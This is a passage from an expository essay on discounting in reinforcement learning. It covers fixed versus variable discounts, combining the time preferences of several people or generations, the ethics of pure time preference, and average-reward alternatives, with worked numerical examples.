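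Feinberg and Huang (2015), in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, describe a more general method, which they trace to Arthur Veinott and Alan Hoffman. It measures utility in different units in different states. They don't treat the cliff, but the method is easy to try on the tripping agent. Its attempt to stay high pays 25, and half the time it slides to the middle path, which is worth 80. The true utility is 182.5. Now halve all utilities on the high path and set γ to 0.9:

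1. The reward for trying to stay becomes 12.5.
2. A successful attempt contributes 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 times the utility of being on the high path. Halving both sides leaves this unchanged, so the model needs a probability of 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 for staying.
3. A slip contributes 1.2 × 0.5 × 80 = 48 in the old units and 24 in the new ones. The model needs a probability of 24/(0.9 × 80) = 1/3 for slipping.
4. These probabilities add up to 1. The new value X satisfies X = 12.5 + 0.9 × (2/3 × X + 1/3 × 80), which gives 91.25, half of 182.5.

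An ordinary MDP with γ = 0.9 can therefore represent a Γ of 1.2, provided the model replaces even odds with odds of two to one. Feinberg and Huang prove that this kind of transformation preserves every policy's value up to a positive factor that depends only on the starting state, so it ranks all policies correctly from any given state.

Their method requires the total weight of the future to stay below some limit K under every policy, and the fixed discount to be at least 1 − 1/K, so that its effective horizon is at least K steps. The tripping agent's K is 17.5, so the method requires a γ of at least about 0.943. Halving the utilities works with a γ of 0.9, but the factor of one half was chosen for this case.

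Changing the odds also affects other moves. Stepping down from the high path is worth 70, so it must be worth 35 in the new units. Its reward becomes −1, and with γ = 0.9 the modeled probability of reaching the middle path must be 1/2. The other half of the time, the modeled step ends at zero, although the real step never fails.

False probabilities do no harm when a computer is solving a fully specified problem. Feinberg and Huang use the transformation for this purpose and show that Howard's policy iteration goes through the same sequence of policies for the original and transformed problems. But a household assistant with such a model would give wrong answers about how likely an accident is, so it would need a second, accurate model for everything except choosing actions.

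An agent that learns from experience has a further difficulty, because it observes the real odds. The tripping agent stays on the high path half the time, even if its model uses a probability of 2/3. Its designer could correct for this by weighting each observed success by (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3. But the agent would then multiply the value of the next state by 0.9 × 4/3 = 1.2, which reintroduces the variable discount.

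White argued for keeping the description of the world separate from the objective for much the same reasons. White also considered a milder rewrite, which moves discounts from individual transitions into additional states. With n states and A actions, this can require An² + n states, or 40,100 for 100 states and 4 actions. Agents with different discounts would also need different models of the same world, so they could share less of what they learn. Changing the transition probabilities limits sharing too, because each new set of discounts requires a new set of false probabilities.

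### Where would Γ come from?

The defender has shown that a fixed γ excludes very little if the designer may change everything else. The second and third repairs give every policy its true utility for the cliff walker, in suitable units. The claim that no fixed discount can express these preferences therefore holds only if the states and probabilities can't be changed.

The critic can reply that the second and third repairs require a complete table of Γ, and the first requires the best utilities. A designer who has the table could give it to the agent directly. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) does this by making the discount a variable in the model with its own equation, and reports that variable discounting poses no fundamental obstacle.

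Agents can learn variable discounts, which weakens the case for a fixed one, but *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can't do so simply by reducing their own prediction errors. The discount multiplies the estimate of future reward in the target the agent is trying to predict, so lowering it can shrink the error without teaching the agent anything. A state-dependent discount trained this way on a simulated navigation task became almost constant, with a standard deviation across states of 0.0014. Training it instead to match returns measured over several steps with a separate reference discount raised the standard deviation to 0.022. This version also beat a fixed discount in a four-week trial at a logistics company.

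That is encouraging for variable discounts as a tool for learning, but the method takes the rewards as given and uses a single reference discount. Someone would still have to ask a person to learn that they care half as much about the future after a step on the high path. Pitis suggests that people may find it easier to judge accumulated weights than individual discounts. On the cliff, staying forever on the high, middle and low paths would count as 2, 8 and 10 full steps, which are the sums of their discounts over time.

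He also suggests a compromise that keeps fixed discounts for narrow tasks. The agent first chooses a goal using preferences stated directly over goals, then plans how to reach it with a goal-specific MDP. The designer of a cliff walker would assign a value of 50 to staying high and 0 to staying in the middle, and a fixed γ would only have to guide the walk to the chosen path. This is consistent with the record of fixed discounting in games, where the goal is also set in advance. But the designer still has to compare goals that take different amounts of time, so part of the discounting problem remains in the choice of goals.

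### An agent that is still learning

The first repair is enough for an agent that reliably finds the best policy, whatever the value of γ. But a learning agent has to compare suboptimal policies along the way, and with the first repair it can rank them wrongly. Suppose the cliff walker is staying high and hasn't yet discovered the low path. If it tries stepping down and staying in the middle, the ranking error described earlier leads it to adopt the new policy, even though that policy's true utility is −2 and the old one's is 50.

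If the walker keeps exploring a cliff with only three paths, it will very likely find the low path and correct its mistake. A household assistant has far more options than it can ever try, so it may well settle on a policy like taking the middle path. Its designer can rely on the guarantee from Theorem 7 only if they know that Γ never exceeds γ and that the assistant's policy is close to the best available, and the assistant's own estimates can't establish either condition.

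## Can one fixed discount serve several people or generations?

The repairs so far are for an agent that serves a single set of preferences. A household has several, and even one person may want things that call for different amounts of patience. In 2023, Pitis proved that an agent can't in general combine such preferences into Markovian rewards with a fixed discount. The proof also rules out the variable discount he proposed in 2019.

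### One day of play

Pitis's example is a daily choice between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and the discount factor for play is 0.5, because the pleasure of play comes mostly from today. A day of work is worth 0.3 and the factor for work is 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted sums:

| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
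| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so if it replans, it will play again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table. Neither objective would cause a reversal by itself, because each has a fixed discount.

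A designer might instead add the two rewards and apply one γ to the total. Today's action doesn't affect tomorrow's options, so the agent chooses 0.5 for play over 0.3 for work every day, whatever γ is. If the designer raises the reward for work above 0.5, the agent works every day. No Markovian reward makes playing exactly once the only best plan, because in a world with one state, repeating some single action every day is always optimal. Pitis's earlier method of rewriting the reward to preserve the best policy therefore fails here. In defense of fixed discounting, the loss is small, since working every day still achieves 94% of the best total.

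### Why the discounts have to match

The theorem has four main premises:

1. Each person's preferences, and the agent's, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so expected utilities can represent them.
2. Each person and the agent are time consistent.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the agent. This is Pareto indifference. Pitis chose it over a stronger condition so that the agent may oppose the wishes of, say, a sociopath.
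4. The agent can combine any mix of preferences, including different time preferences, and everyone's preferences make some difference to its own.

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the first and third premises force the agent's utility to be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities (plus a constant), with the same weights in every state. The rest of the proof shows that such a sum can't be time consistent unless everyone has the same discount. For two people with weights w₁ and w₂, it goes as follows:

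1. Take two plans that begin with the same action and then differ. Let D₁ and D₂ be how much better the first plan is for each person from tomorrow on. Tomorrow, the agent will judge it better by w₁D₁ + w₂D₂.
2. Judged today, each person's difference shrinks by their own discount, so the agent judges the first plan better by w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.
3. Because the agent is time consistent, today's figure must equal tomorrow's multiplied by the agent's own discount, Γ.
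4. Choose plans between which the second person is indifferent, so that D₂ = 0. Then Γ must equal γ₁. Choose plans with D₁ = 0, and Γ must equal γ₂.

In the example, the play objective is indifferent between playing only tomorrow and playing every day except tomorrow, since both are worth 0.5 when tomorrow comes. The work objective strongly prefers playing only tomorrow. The agent's discount must be 0.9 for this pair of options, but 0.5 for pairs that differ only in their value to the play objective.

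Letting Γ vary with the state and action doesn't help, because both requirements apply to the same action in the same state. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer Pitis's variable discount to a fixed one.

A defender could reject the fourth premise. If everyone has, or should have, the same discount, the agent can add up Markovian rewards without conflict. Pitis raises the possibility of an "objective" time preference that would override the preferences people express, but leaves it for future work. He also notes that Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared probabilities, so the agent has to use one set of beliefs on everyone's behalf.

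### Compromises between patient and impatient people

An obvious compromise is to split the difference. Suppose one member of a household has γ = 0.5 per day, another has 0.9, and their assistant uses 0.7. Offer them a deal that brings 47 units today, costs 140 tomorrow and brings 100 the day after:

- At γ = 0.5, the deal is worth 47 − 70 + 25 = 2.
- At γ = 0.9, it is worth 47 − 126 + 81 = 2.
- At γ = 0.7, it is worth 47 − 98 + 49 = −2.

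The assistant turns down a deal that both people want, the impatient one for its early gain and the patient one for its late gain. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, used deals like this to prove that an agent with a fixed discount that respects unanimous preferences must have the same discount as some member of the group. If no two members have the same discount, that member's preferences determine all of the agent's choices. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) proves a similar result for choices between uncertain arrival dates for a single reward.

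Voting doesn't produce a workable discount either. Jackson and Yariv give an example with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, in which a majority prefers a second plan to the first, a third to the second, and the first to the third. The person with the middle discount factor can't decide the outcome as a median voter would, because people disagree both about how soon rewards should come and about how to spread them over time.

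Adding up people's utilities with constant weights respects their unanimous preferences but causes the group's preferences to reverse over time. Jackson and Yariv describe a couple, Constantine and Patience, with daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. Together they value 10 units today at 20 and 15 units tomorrow at 19.5, so they take the 10. If both rewards are a day further away, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they choose to wait for the 15. An even mix of fixed discounts is hyperbolic, as in Fedus and colleagues' agent, so a large group can look hyperbolic even if every member discounts at a fixed rate.

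The average discount also implies a lower annual rate for more distant rewards, because impatient people give the distant future almost no weight. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, reached this conclusion for public projects with unknown future interest rates by averaging discount factors rather than rates. Suppose annual rates of 1% and 5% are equally likely. A benefit 500 years away then has an average weight of 0.0034, about the same as under a constant rate of 1.14%. At the average rate of 3%, its weight would be 11,000 times smaller.

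In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) applied the same method to disagreement among the 2,160 economists he surveyed. The discount rates they gave averaged about 4% a year but varied widely. A gamma distribution with that average and spread gives an effective rate of about 1.2% after 100 years and 0.3% after 500. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) describes the very long run under this method as a dictatorship of the patient. Another calculation seemed equally reasonable but pointed to the opposite policy. In *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, Gollier and Weitzman (2010) showed that the two calculations agree once people plan their spending optimally and the probabilities allow for risk, and that the rate should decline.

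### Weights that change with time

Pitis keeps the agent consistent by letting its weights depend on history. As in the earlier mix of fixed discounts, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount after every step. If play and work both start with a weight of 1, their weights on the second day are 0.5 and 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

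The running factor described earlier can represent this in a model with a fixed discount. With γ = 0.9, the reward for work stays at 0.3, while the reward for play falls from 0.5 on the first day to 0.28 on the second. The agent plays once and then works. A designer could also use γ = 0.5 and let the reward for work grow from 0.3 to 0.54, and the agent would make the same choices. The theorem therefore allows a fixed γ if the state records enough history, but γ no longer measures the agent's patience.

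Pitis's remedy leaves the agent's overall discount open. He suggests taking the highest individual discount or rescaling the weights to add up to 1, among other options, and calls the choice a normative question. The choice affects only how the agent compares prospects that follow different histories, not how it ranks plans from its present situation. Someone also has to choose the starting weights, which determine how much each person counts.

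Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, derived the same shifting weights in a reply to Jackson and Yariv. They showed that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency also required stationarity and time invariance, the properties that Halevy distinguished. A group can be consistent without being dictatorial if it gives up time invariance and measures time from a fixed starting date. Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, also found that collective preferences can be consistent without being stationary, and that they can be both stationary and Pareto optimal only if everyone has the same discount rate.

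Under these weights, the patient person's preferences gradually come to dominate. If the two people start with equal weights, the one with γ = 0.9 has 95% of the total weight after five days. Millner and Heal give an example in which constant weights are worse, even though this shift may seem unfair. Twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives them equal shares. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who still gives them equal weight would transfer some of Bertha's savings to Ada. The shifting weights prevent this by accounting for Ada's earlier spending.

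In experiments, people who choose for a group rarely follow a fixed discount. Jackson and Yariv asked participants to choose for people whose discounts differed. Three quarters of the participants were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent by the study's definition. But Millner and Heal point out that the participants made one-off choices, so the results can't show whether they would have kept to a plan.

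### Should the first day decide everything?

Full consistency has a drawback when preferences change or new people arrive. The agent's first set of weights governs every later choice, so people who join the household in year 20 must live with priorities that others set before they came. Pitis objects that no generation should be bound to carry out its ancestors' preferences.

He proposes "historical discounting", which gradually reduces the influence of past preferences. At each step, the agent updates the weights as before, then mixes in the weights the current decision-maker would choose. The updated weights get a share η and the current decision-maker's get 1 − η. At η = 1 the agent is fully consistent, and at η = 0 it uses only the current decision-maker's weights at each step.

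To test this, Pitis changed the example so that over the first ten steps, the taste for daily play gives way to a taste for occasional play, which is rewarding only after a long enough break. The last column shows how good the result is by the standards of the first step:

| η | What the agent does | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
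| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98, the first decision-maker loses less than 0.1%, because a discounting agent gives little weight to what happens after 50 steps. Later decision-makers wait a long time for the occasional play they want. At η = 0.5 they wait much less, but the first decision-maker loses 8%. Pitis gives no rule for choosing η, which is in effect a second discount applied to the past. Still, the example shows that a small departure from consistency can give later people some influence while the first loses little.

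### May an agent discount people who live later?

People who haven't been born can't tell an agent how patient to be, so someone else has to decide how much they count. Millner and Heal separate this decision from people's impatience about their own lives. Someone may prefer a holiday this year to a better one next year without thinking that their grandchildren's holidays matter less than their own. An agent could respect each person's impatience about their own life and still give every generation equal weight.

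The case against pure time preference is based on impartiality. Henry Sidgwick argued in the nineteenth century that the date of someone's happiness doesn't affect its value. Frank Ramsey, who founded the economic theory of saving, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" in 1928. Derek Parfit wrote in 1983 that a "mere difference in timing is in itself morally neutral". He accepted that distant effects are often less certain and differ in other ways, but thought that delay was too rough a measure of these differences. On his view, an agent should allow for uncertainty where it exists, rather than cut everything by the same percentage each year.

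Small yearly rates add up to large differences over centuries. The table shows how many future deaths count as much as one death today:

| Pure time preference per year | In 100 years | In 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 12 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 145 |
| 2% | 7.2 | 20,000 |

An agent that discounts at 1% a year would let 144 people die 500 years from now to save one person today, even if it were certain of both outcomes.

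Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, asked philosophers and economists which discount rate they would choose. Zero was the most common rate of pure time preference in both groups, chosen by 64% of the philosophers who answered and 25% of the economists. The median was 0% for philosophers and 0.5% for economists. Only 29 philosophers took part, and only about half of them gave numbers, so the philosophers' figures are rough.

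Both groups gave most support to a 2% discount rate for money. Discounting money can be justified even when discounting well-being isn't, because an extra dollar does less for people later if they grow richer. A designer whose rewards represent well-being should therefore not copy the 2% into γ.

### Extinction, family and sacrifice

In the survey by Nesje and colleagues, the most common reason for a positive rate was the chance that nobody will be there to benefit. Nicholas Stern's review of climate policy used 0.1% a year for this risk, and one economist in the survey suggested about 0.2%. A constant, known risk supports a fixed discount, as it does for a robot that may break down, but these estimates support only a very small one. For an agent that plans in daily steps, 0.1% a year means a γ of about 0.999997. The usual 0.99 would give a benefit one year away only 2.6% of the weight of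 an immediate one. If the agent's own actions affect the risk, the risk belongs in the agent's model of the world instead of in the discount.

Another defence is that people are entitled to care more about those close to them. Kenneth Arrow held that morality doesn't require complete impartiality. But these ties don't fade at a constant rate. Most people feel closer to their grandchildren than to strangers 300 years from now, but as Weitzman observed in 1998, hardly anyone cares much whether an event happens in three centuries or four. A fixed annual discount of 1% gives the later event 2.7 times less weight. Special ties would support a weight that falls steeply for a few generations and then levels off. These ties also belong to particular people, so an agent that serves several generations has no obvious reason to adopt those of the first.

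Someone could argue on democratic grounds that an agent should discount the future if the people it serves do. Parfit replied that the democratic argument concerns what a government should do when most people favour a discount, not whether they are right to favour it. A developer must similarly choose between following users' views about later generations and limiting how far the agent acts on them.

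Arrow's more practical objection is that a zero rate may require too much sacrifice from people alive now. Suppose that a sacrifice today brings 1 unit a year forever. Without a discount, the total benefit is infinite, so any finite sacrifice seems worthwhile. In a more realistic calculation, Arrow found that a zero rate could require people to save over two thirds of their income (Greaves, 2017, *Discounting for Public Policy*). Critics reply that the figure depends on how much extra income is worth to richer people and how fast technology improves. A designer worried about excessive sacrifice could also limit it directly. A discount is a less precise way to do this, because it also reduces the weight of distant harms that could be prevented with almost no sacrifice.

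Eden (2023) gives the defender a newer argument, based on fairness between people alive at the same time. If people discount their own futures, a planner who respects this and gives every generation equal weight will give little weight to anyone's old age. In Eden's illustration, people aged 80 consume a tenth as much as people aged 20. To treat the age groups equally, the planner has to discount later generations at the rate people discount their own futures.

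The argument works only if the planner should accept people's private impatience as it is. If that impatience is largely a mistake, as Enke and colleagues' experiments suggest for much of the impatience they measured, the planner could correct it and use a zero rate for both people's own futures and later generations. A defender can still say that an agent has to apply some consistent rule to both, and that discounting only one of them leads to odd results.

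### When the generations never end

If the number of generations is finite, an agent can give them all equal weight and add up their well-being. With infinitely many, equal treatment conflicts with the Pareto principle, under which a plan is better if it helps someone and harms nobody. Suppose generations alternate between good and bad lives, written 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. If the second generation's life improves, the sequence starts 1, 1, 1, 0 and is better by the Pareto principle. But both sequences contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other. Equal treatment means that the order doesn't matter, so the two sequences are equally good.

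This proof allows infinitely many generations to change places. Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that a conflict remains even if equal treatment only means that swapping two generations makes no difference, provided that small changes in well-being never cause jumps in the ranking. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped Diamond's condition about jumps and proved in 2003 that no numerical measure can satisfy both this weaker form of equal treatment and the Pareto principle. Because reinforcement learning represents value as a number, an agent that plans for an endless future has to give up either this form of equal treatment or the Pareto principle.

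Discounting does not treat generations equally. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the first 500 years have 99.3% of the total weight, leaving 0.7% for all later years. Objectives that depend only on the long run tend to violate the Pareto principle instead. Pitis notes that an agent following such an objective would work every day in his example, although playing once would benefit the first decision-maker and harm nobody.

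In 1996, Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a compromise that adds a separate term for the long-run level to the discounted sum. Suppose one plan gives 1 unit a year for 500 years and then nothing, and another gives 0.9 a year forever. If an agent discounts at 1% a year, with weights that add up to 1, the plans are worth 0.993 and 0.9, so it picks the first. If the discounted sum instead counts for 80% and the long-run level for 20%, the plans are worth 0.794 and 0.9, so the agent picks the second.

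However, combining the long-run term with a fixed discount can leave the agent with no best plan. For example, a reform might cost 10 units in the year it happens and then bring 0.05 units a year forever. At a 1% discount rate, the benefits are worth only 5 units, so the discounted part favours delay. The long-run part is the same whenever the reform happens, as long as it happens eventually. Reforming after a delay of about 140 years or more is better than never reforming, but waiting another year is always slightly better still, so there is no best date.

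The dated weights that Hutter recommended, 1/(t(t+1)), avoid this in the example. Their yearly rate of decline falls towards zero, so the reform's lasting benefits eventually outweigh its cost even in the discounted part. The best date for the reform is then around year 400.

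## Is average reward a better default for agents that never stop?

The dated weights that Hutter recommended change the pattern of discounting. A more radical change is to drop discounting and have the agent maximise its average reward per step over the long run. This is the main alternative to a fixed discount for tasks that never end.

### How an agent can maximise an average

A policy's average reward is its expected total reward over N steps, divided by N, as N grows without limit. If the policy settles into a routine, this average depends only on the fraction of time the agent spends in each state. A heating system that spends 90% of its time in a state with a reward of 2 per step and 10% in a state with a reward of −3 has an average reward of 1.5.

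The average alone doesn't tell the agent what to do next, since a single action rarely changes it. Average-reward algorithms therefore also learn a relative value h(s) for each state, the total amount by which the rewards after s exceed the average. For the best policy, with average reward r̄, these satisfy

r̄ + h(s) = maxₐ {R(s, a) + E[h(s′)]}

This is the Bellman equation with γ = 1 and the average reward subtracted at every step, which keeps the sums finite. Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* that when the rewards and probabilities are known, the best policy can be found in polynomial time under either objective.

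Average reward also suits tasks whose steps differ in length, which are awkward to handle with a fixed γ. The agent can maximise reward per day instead of reward per step, so a two-day job worth 10 units (5 per day) beats a ten-day job worth 30 (3 per day). Few learning algorithms do this so far. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026) knew of only two before their own, which they present in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*.

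### When no policy is best in every state

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) object to discounting for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. They draw on chapter 10 of the field's standard textbook, which one of them, Richard Sutton, co-wrote.

Their objection starts from the usual definition of an optimal policy, one whose discounted value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. Some pairs of policies can't be ranked this way, because each is better in some states and worse in others. This isn't a problem if the agent can choose an action separately for each state, since Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that some policy is then best in every state. But large problems have too many states for this, so the agent has to use a compact formula, such as a neural network, that can represent only some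 of the possible policies. These may not include the best policy, and if they don't, there may be no policy among them that is better than or equal to the others in every state.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a robot alternates between rooms A and B and can't tell them apart, so it has to press the same button in both. The left button pays 3 in A and nothing in B. The right button pays nothing in A and 2.8 in B. At γ = 0.9, the two policies have these values:

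| Policy | Value from A | Value from B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 15.79 | 14.21 | 1.5 |
| Always right | 13.26 | 14.74 | 1.4 |

Always pressing left is better when the robot starts in room A, and always pressing right is better when it starts in room B. Neither policy is optimal by the usual definition, which requires a policy to be best from every starting state. If the robot could tell the rooms apart, it could meet that definition by pressing left in A and right in B. Average reward gives each policy a single number regardless of where the robot starts, so the two policies can be ranked, and left ranks first.

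### Why γ drops out of the long-run average

One way to get a single number from discounted values is to average them over the states that the policy visits, weighting each state by the share of time spent there. Naik and colleagues show that this brings back average reward, whatever γ is:

1. Let J be the average of a policy's discounted values, weighted in this way.
2. The value of each state is its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.
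3. Average both sides over the states visited. The rewards average to r̄. The next states occur in the same long-run proportions as the present ones, so their values average to J again.
4. Therefore J = r̄ + γJ, which gives J = r̄/(1−γ).

In the table, the values for always pressing left average 15, which is 1.5/0.1, and those for always pressing right average 14. Since 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, changing γ rescales all the scores without changing their order, even at γ = 0. The result also holds for other discounting that depends only on delay, provided the weights have a finite sum, which rules out the hyperbolic weights 1/(1+kt).

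An ordinary discounting agent does not necessarily maximise average reward. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two loops. Going left gives a reward of 1 at once, and going right gives 2 after five steps. If each loop takes five steps to return to the start, and the 2 arrives on the fifth, the average reward per step is 0.2 for left and 0.4 for right.

At the start, an agent using discounted values compares 1 with 2γ⁴, since the fifth reward comes four steps after the first. It goes left if γ is below about 0.841 and right if γ is above that. Repeating the loops doesn't change the threshold, because they are equally long. Average reward also depends on loop length. If the left loop took only two steps, it would earn 0.5 per step and be the better choice by that measure.

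At γ = 0.5, the value at the start is 1.03 for going left forever and 0.13 for going right forever, so the agent goes left. But the average value over the five states of each loop is 0.4 for left and 0.8 for right, as the identity requires. The right loop has the higher average because the agent spends most of its time closer to the reward of 2 than it was at the start. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state, compare actions only in the agent's current state, so γ affects which policy they choose.

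### Can the designer pick a starting point?

A defender of fixed discounting can reply that we can score each policy by its expected discounted value from the states where the agent is likely to start. Each policy then gets a single number, so any finite set of policies that the agent can represent contains a best one.

Naik and colleagues accept that this is an objective but think it's the wrong one for a task that never ends. They argue that it gives too much weight to the early part of the agent's life, even though the agent may never return to its starting states. If the robot starts in B, the right-hand button scores higher, even though it earns 0.1 less per step forever. A designer who scored the same two policies one step later, from A, would choose the left-hand button. They add that any other fixed weighting of states is extra information that someone would have to give the agent.

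This answer is convincing if the designer uses γ only to keep the total finite, since nothing about the task makes its first 100 steps special. It is weaker if the designer cares more about the near future, because the discount is then meant to give the early steps extra weight, and calling that weight undue assumes the designer is wrong. So the paper's title is too strong. Maximising discounted reward from a chosen start is an optimisation problem, although the resulting policy may perform poorly for the rest of the agent's life.

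### A world that starts over

The same objective can also be written as the average reward in a world that, after every step, continues with probability γ and otherwise returns to a fresh starting state, whatever the agent does.

Each run then works like one of Shapley's games with a constant chance of stopping. Its expected total reward is V, the discounted value from the start, and it lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. Over many runs, the average reward per step is therefore V divided by 1/(1−γ), or (1−γ)V.

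The policy with the highest discounted value in the original world therefore has the highest average reward in the resetting one. With the two loops and γ = 0.5, going left earns 0.52 per step in the resetting world and going right earns 0.06, because most runs end long before reaching the reward of 2. *EVAL* (2025) credits Schwartz with observing in 1993 that average reward can include discounted problems as a special case.

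Writing the objective as average reward with resets makes the assumption behind a fixed discount easy to judge. The assumption fits a simulator that restarts at random. A household assistant's environment doesn't reset every 100 steps, so a fixed discount would need some other justification there.

Real resets can make learning much easier. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained simulated robots on five tasks without resets and on versions that reset with probability 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per step. They measured each improvement as a percentage of how much the agent trained without resets had outperformed random actions. With the best of the three reset rates, the widely used soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm improved by 201% at making a humanoid robot stand up and by 150% at making a four-legged robot run. It gained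 almost nothing on two tasks that involved reaching for or pushing an object.

Resets helped by moving robots out of bad positions they had failed to escape and by keeping them near familiar states. One swimming robot could turn without limit, so its recorded angle kept drifting to values it had never seen. When the experimenters kept the recorded angle within a single turn, three of the four algorithms improved by 347% to 1,608% without any resets. A discount does neither by itself, because it changes how the agent counts rewards and doesn't move the robot.

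### Losses that don't change the average

Rewards over any finite period don't affect a long-run average, as Hutter points out. Suppose one policy loses 1,000 units a day for a century and then earns 1 a day forever, while another earns 1 a day from the start. Both have a long-run average reward of 1, so maximizing only the average gives an agent no reason to avoid the century of losses.

Hutter also applies average reward to the earlier case of a single reward that grows the longer the agent waits. An agent with a known lifespan should collect the reward on the last step, but in the limit of an infinite lifespan, the agent waits forever and gets nothing.

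A common fix is to break ties in average reward by comparing relative values. *Revisiting Value Iteration* (Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann, 2025) defines an optimal policy as one with the highest average reward and, among those policies, the highest relative value in every state. This rules out the century of losses, because the total shortfall counts when the averages are equal. Blackwell-optimal policies also satisfy this definition.

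But the repair applies only to ties. Suppose an average-reward agent can give up 1 million units of reward now to raise its reward from 1 to 1.000001 per day forever. It would need 10¹² days, or about 2.7 billion years, to recover the loss, yet it accepts because the average is higher. This is an extreme case of the excessive sacrifice that worried Arrow. A discounting agent with γ = 0.99 per day values the increase at 0.0001 units and sensibly refuses. However, it would also refuse to give up 101 units for an extra unit every day forever, even though it would recover the loss in less than four months.

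Average reward also leaves open how to combine objectives with different discounts. In the work-and-play example from Pitis, the objective that violated the Pareto principle averaged discounted values over the long run. By the identity, this multiplies the reward for play by 1/(1−0.5), or 2, and the reward for work by 1/(1−0.9), or 10, so working every day scores highest. Without these multipliers, play earns 0.5 per day and work earns 0.3, so an agent that maximised the plain average would switch to playing forever. The designer still has to decide how much each objective counts.

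### Actions that can't be undone

An agent that learns by trial and error may do something it can't reverse. Wan and colleagues explain that no algorithm can guarantee a good policy unless the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, apart from states it visits only temporarily. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, doesn't meet this condition because it can't get up after a fall. Hutter makes the same point about the real world, where losing an arm is permanent.

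Discounting agents also have this problem, since they too must try things to learn what happens. But irreversible actions remove one of the main advantages of average reward, because a policy's average can then depend on where the agent starts. Suppose a robot can never leave the floor of the house it starts on. If one policy earns 2 per step upstairs and 1 downstairs, and another earns the reverse, neither is better on both floors. Average reward then ranks policies only partly, which was the complaint against discounting, and the designer again has to choose likely starting states.

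If someone can pick the robot up after a fall, the designer can treat the fall as an ordinary event with a penalty. Wan and colleagues compared agents trained this way with agents trained to maximize only the rewards before the first reset. Each fall carried a penalty of 10. On a humanoid running task, SAC earned 8.01 per step with the first kind of training and 6.16 with the second. The first kind also led to about 164 resets per 10,000 steps instead of 1.4, but the extra reward from running faster outweighed the penalties for falling.

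The result depends on the penalty for a fall. When the experimenters raised it from 1 to 100, the number of resets dropped from 215 to about 2, and the robot moved almost as fast (the reward per step before the penalty was 7.64 and 7.61). Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, describe how to set this penalty as an open question. Their method ties it to the rewards the agent has recently earned. A designer who stops choosing γ may therefore have to choose a reset penalty instead, although people can probably judge how bad a fall is more easily than how much weight to give the distant future.

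### When the two measures agree

Discounted and average reward can give the same result when applied to a single endless history. Hutter compared the average of all rewards up to some step with the discounted sum of the rewards after it, divided by the sum of those rewards' weights so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. He proved that if both measures converge as the step increases, their limits are equal. This holds for any sequence of bounded rewards and any discount whose weights never rise and have a finite sum, so the environment doesn't have to be an MDP.

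With a fixed γ, if the discounted measure converges, so does the average. The converse fails even for the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, .... Their average converges to 0.5, but at γ = 0.9 the discounted measure alternates between 0.526 when a 1 comes next and 0.474 when a 0 does. The swings are much larger if the runs keep growing, with one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average still converges to 0.5, but the discounted measure swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the runs eventually become longer than any fixed horizon.

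The dated weights 1/(t(t+1)) avoid these swings. Their horizon grows with the agent's age, so the discounted measure converges if and only if the average does. The average can also fail to converge. If each run is twice as long as the last, the average keeps moving between about one third and two thirds, because each new run is long enough to shift it.

These theorems compare two ways of scoring the same history, so they don't imply that agents using the two measures will behave alike. At γ = 0.5, the agent with two loops still goes left and gets half the average reward it could have had. The theorems do support Hutter's case for dated weights, which still count early losses but don't fix a horizon that some later task will exceed.

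### How well the algorithms work

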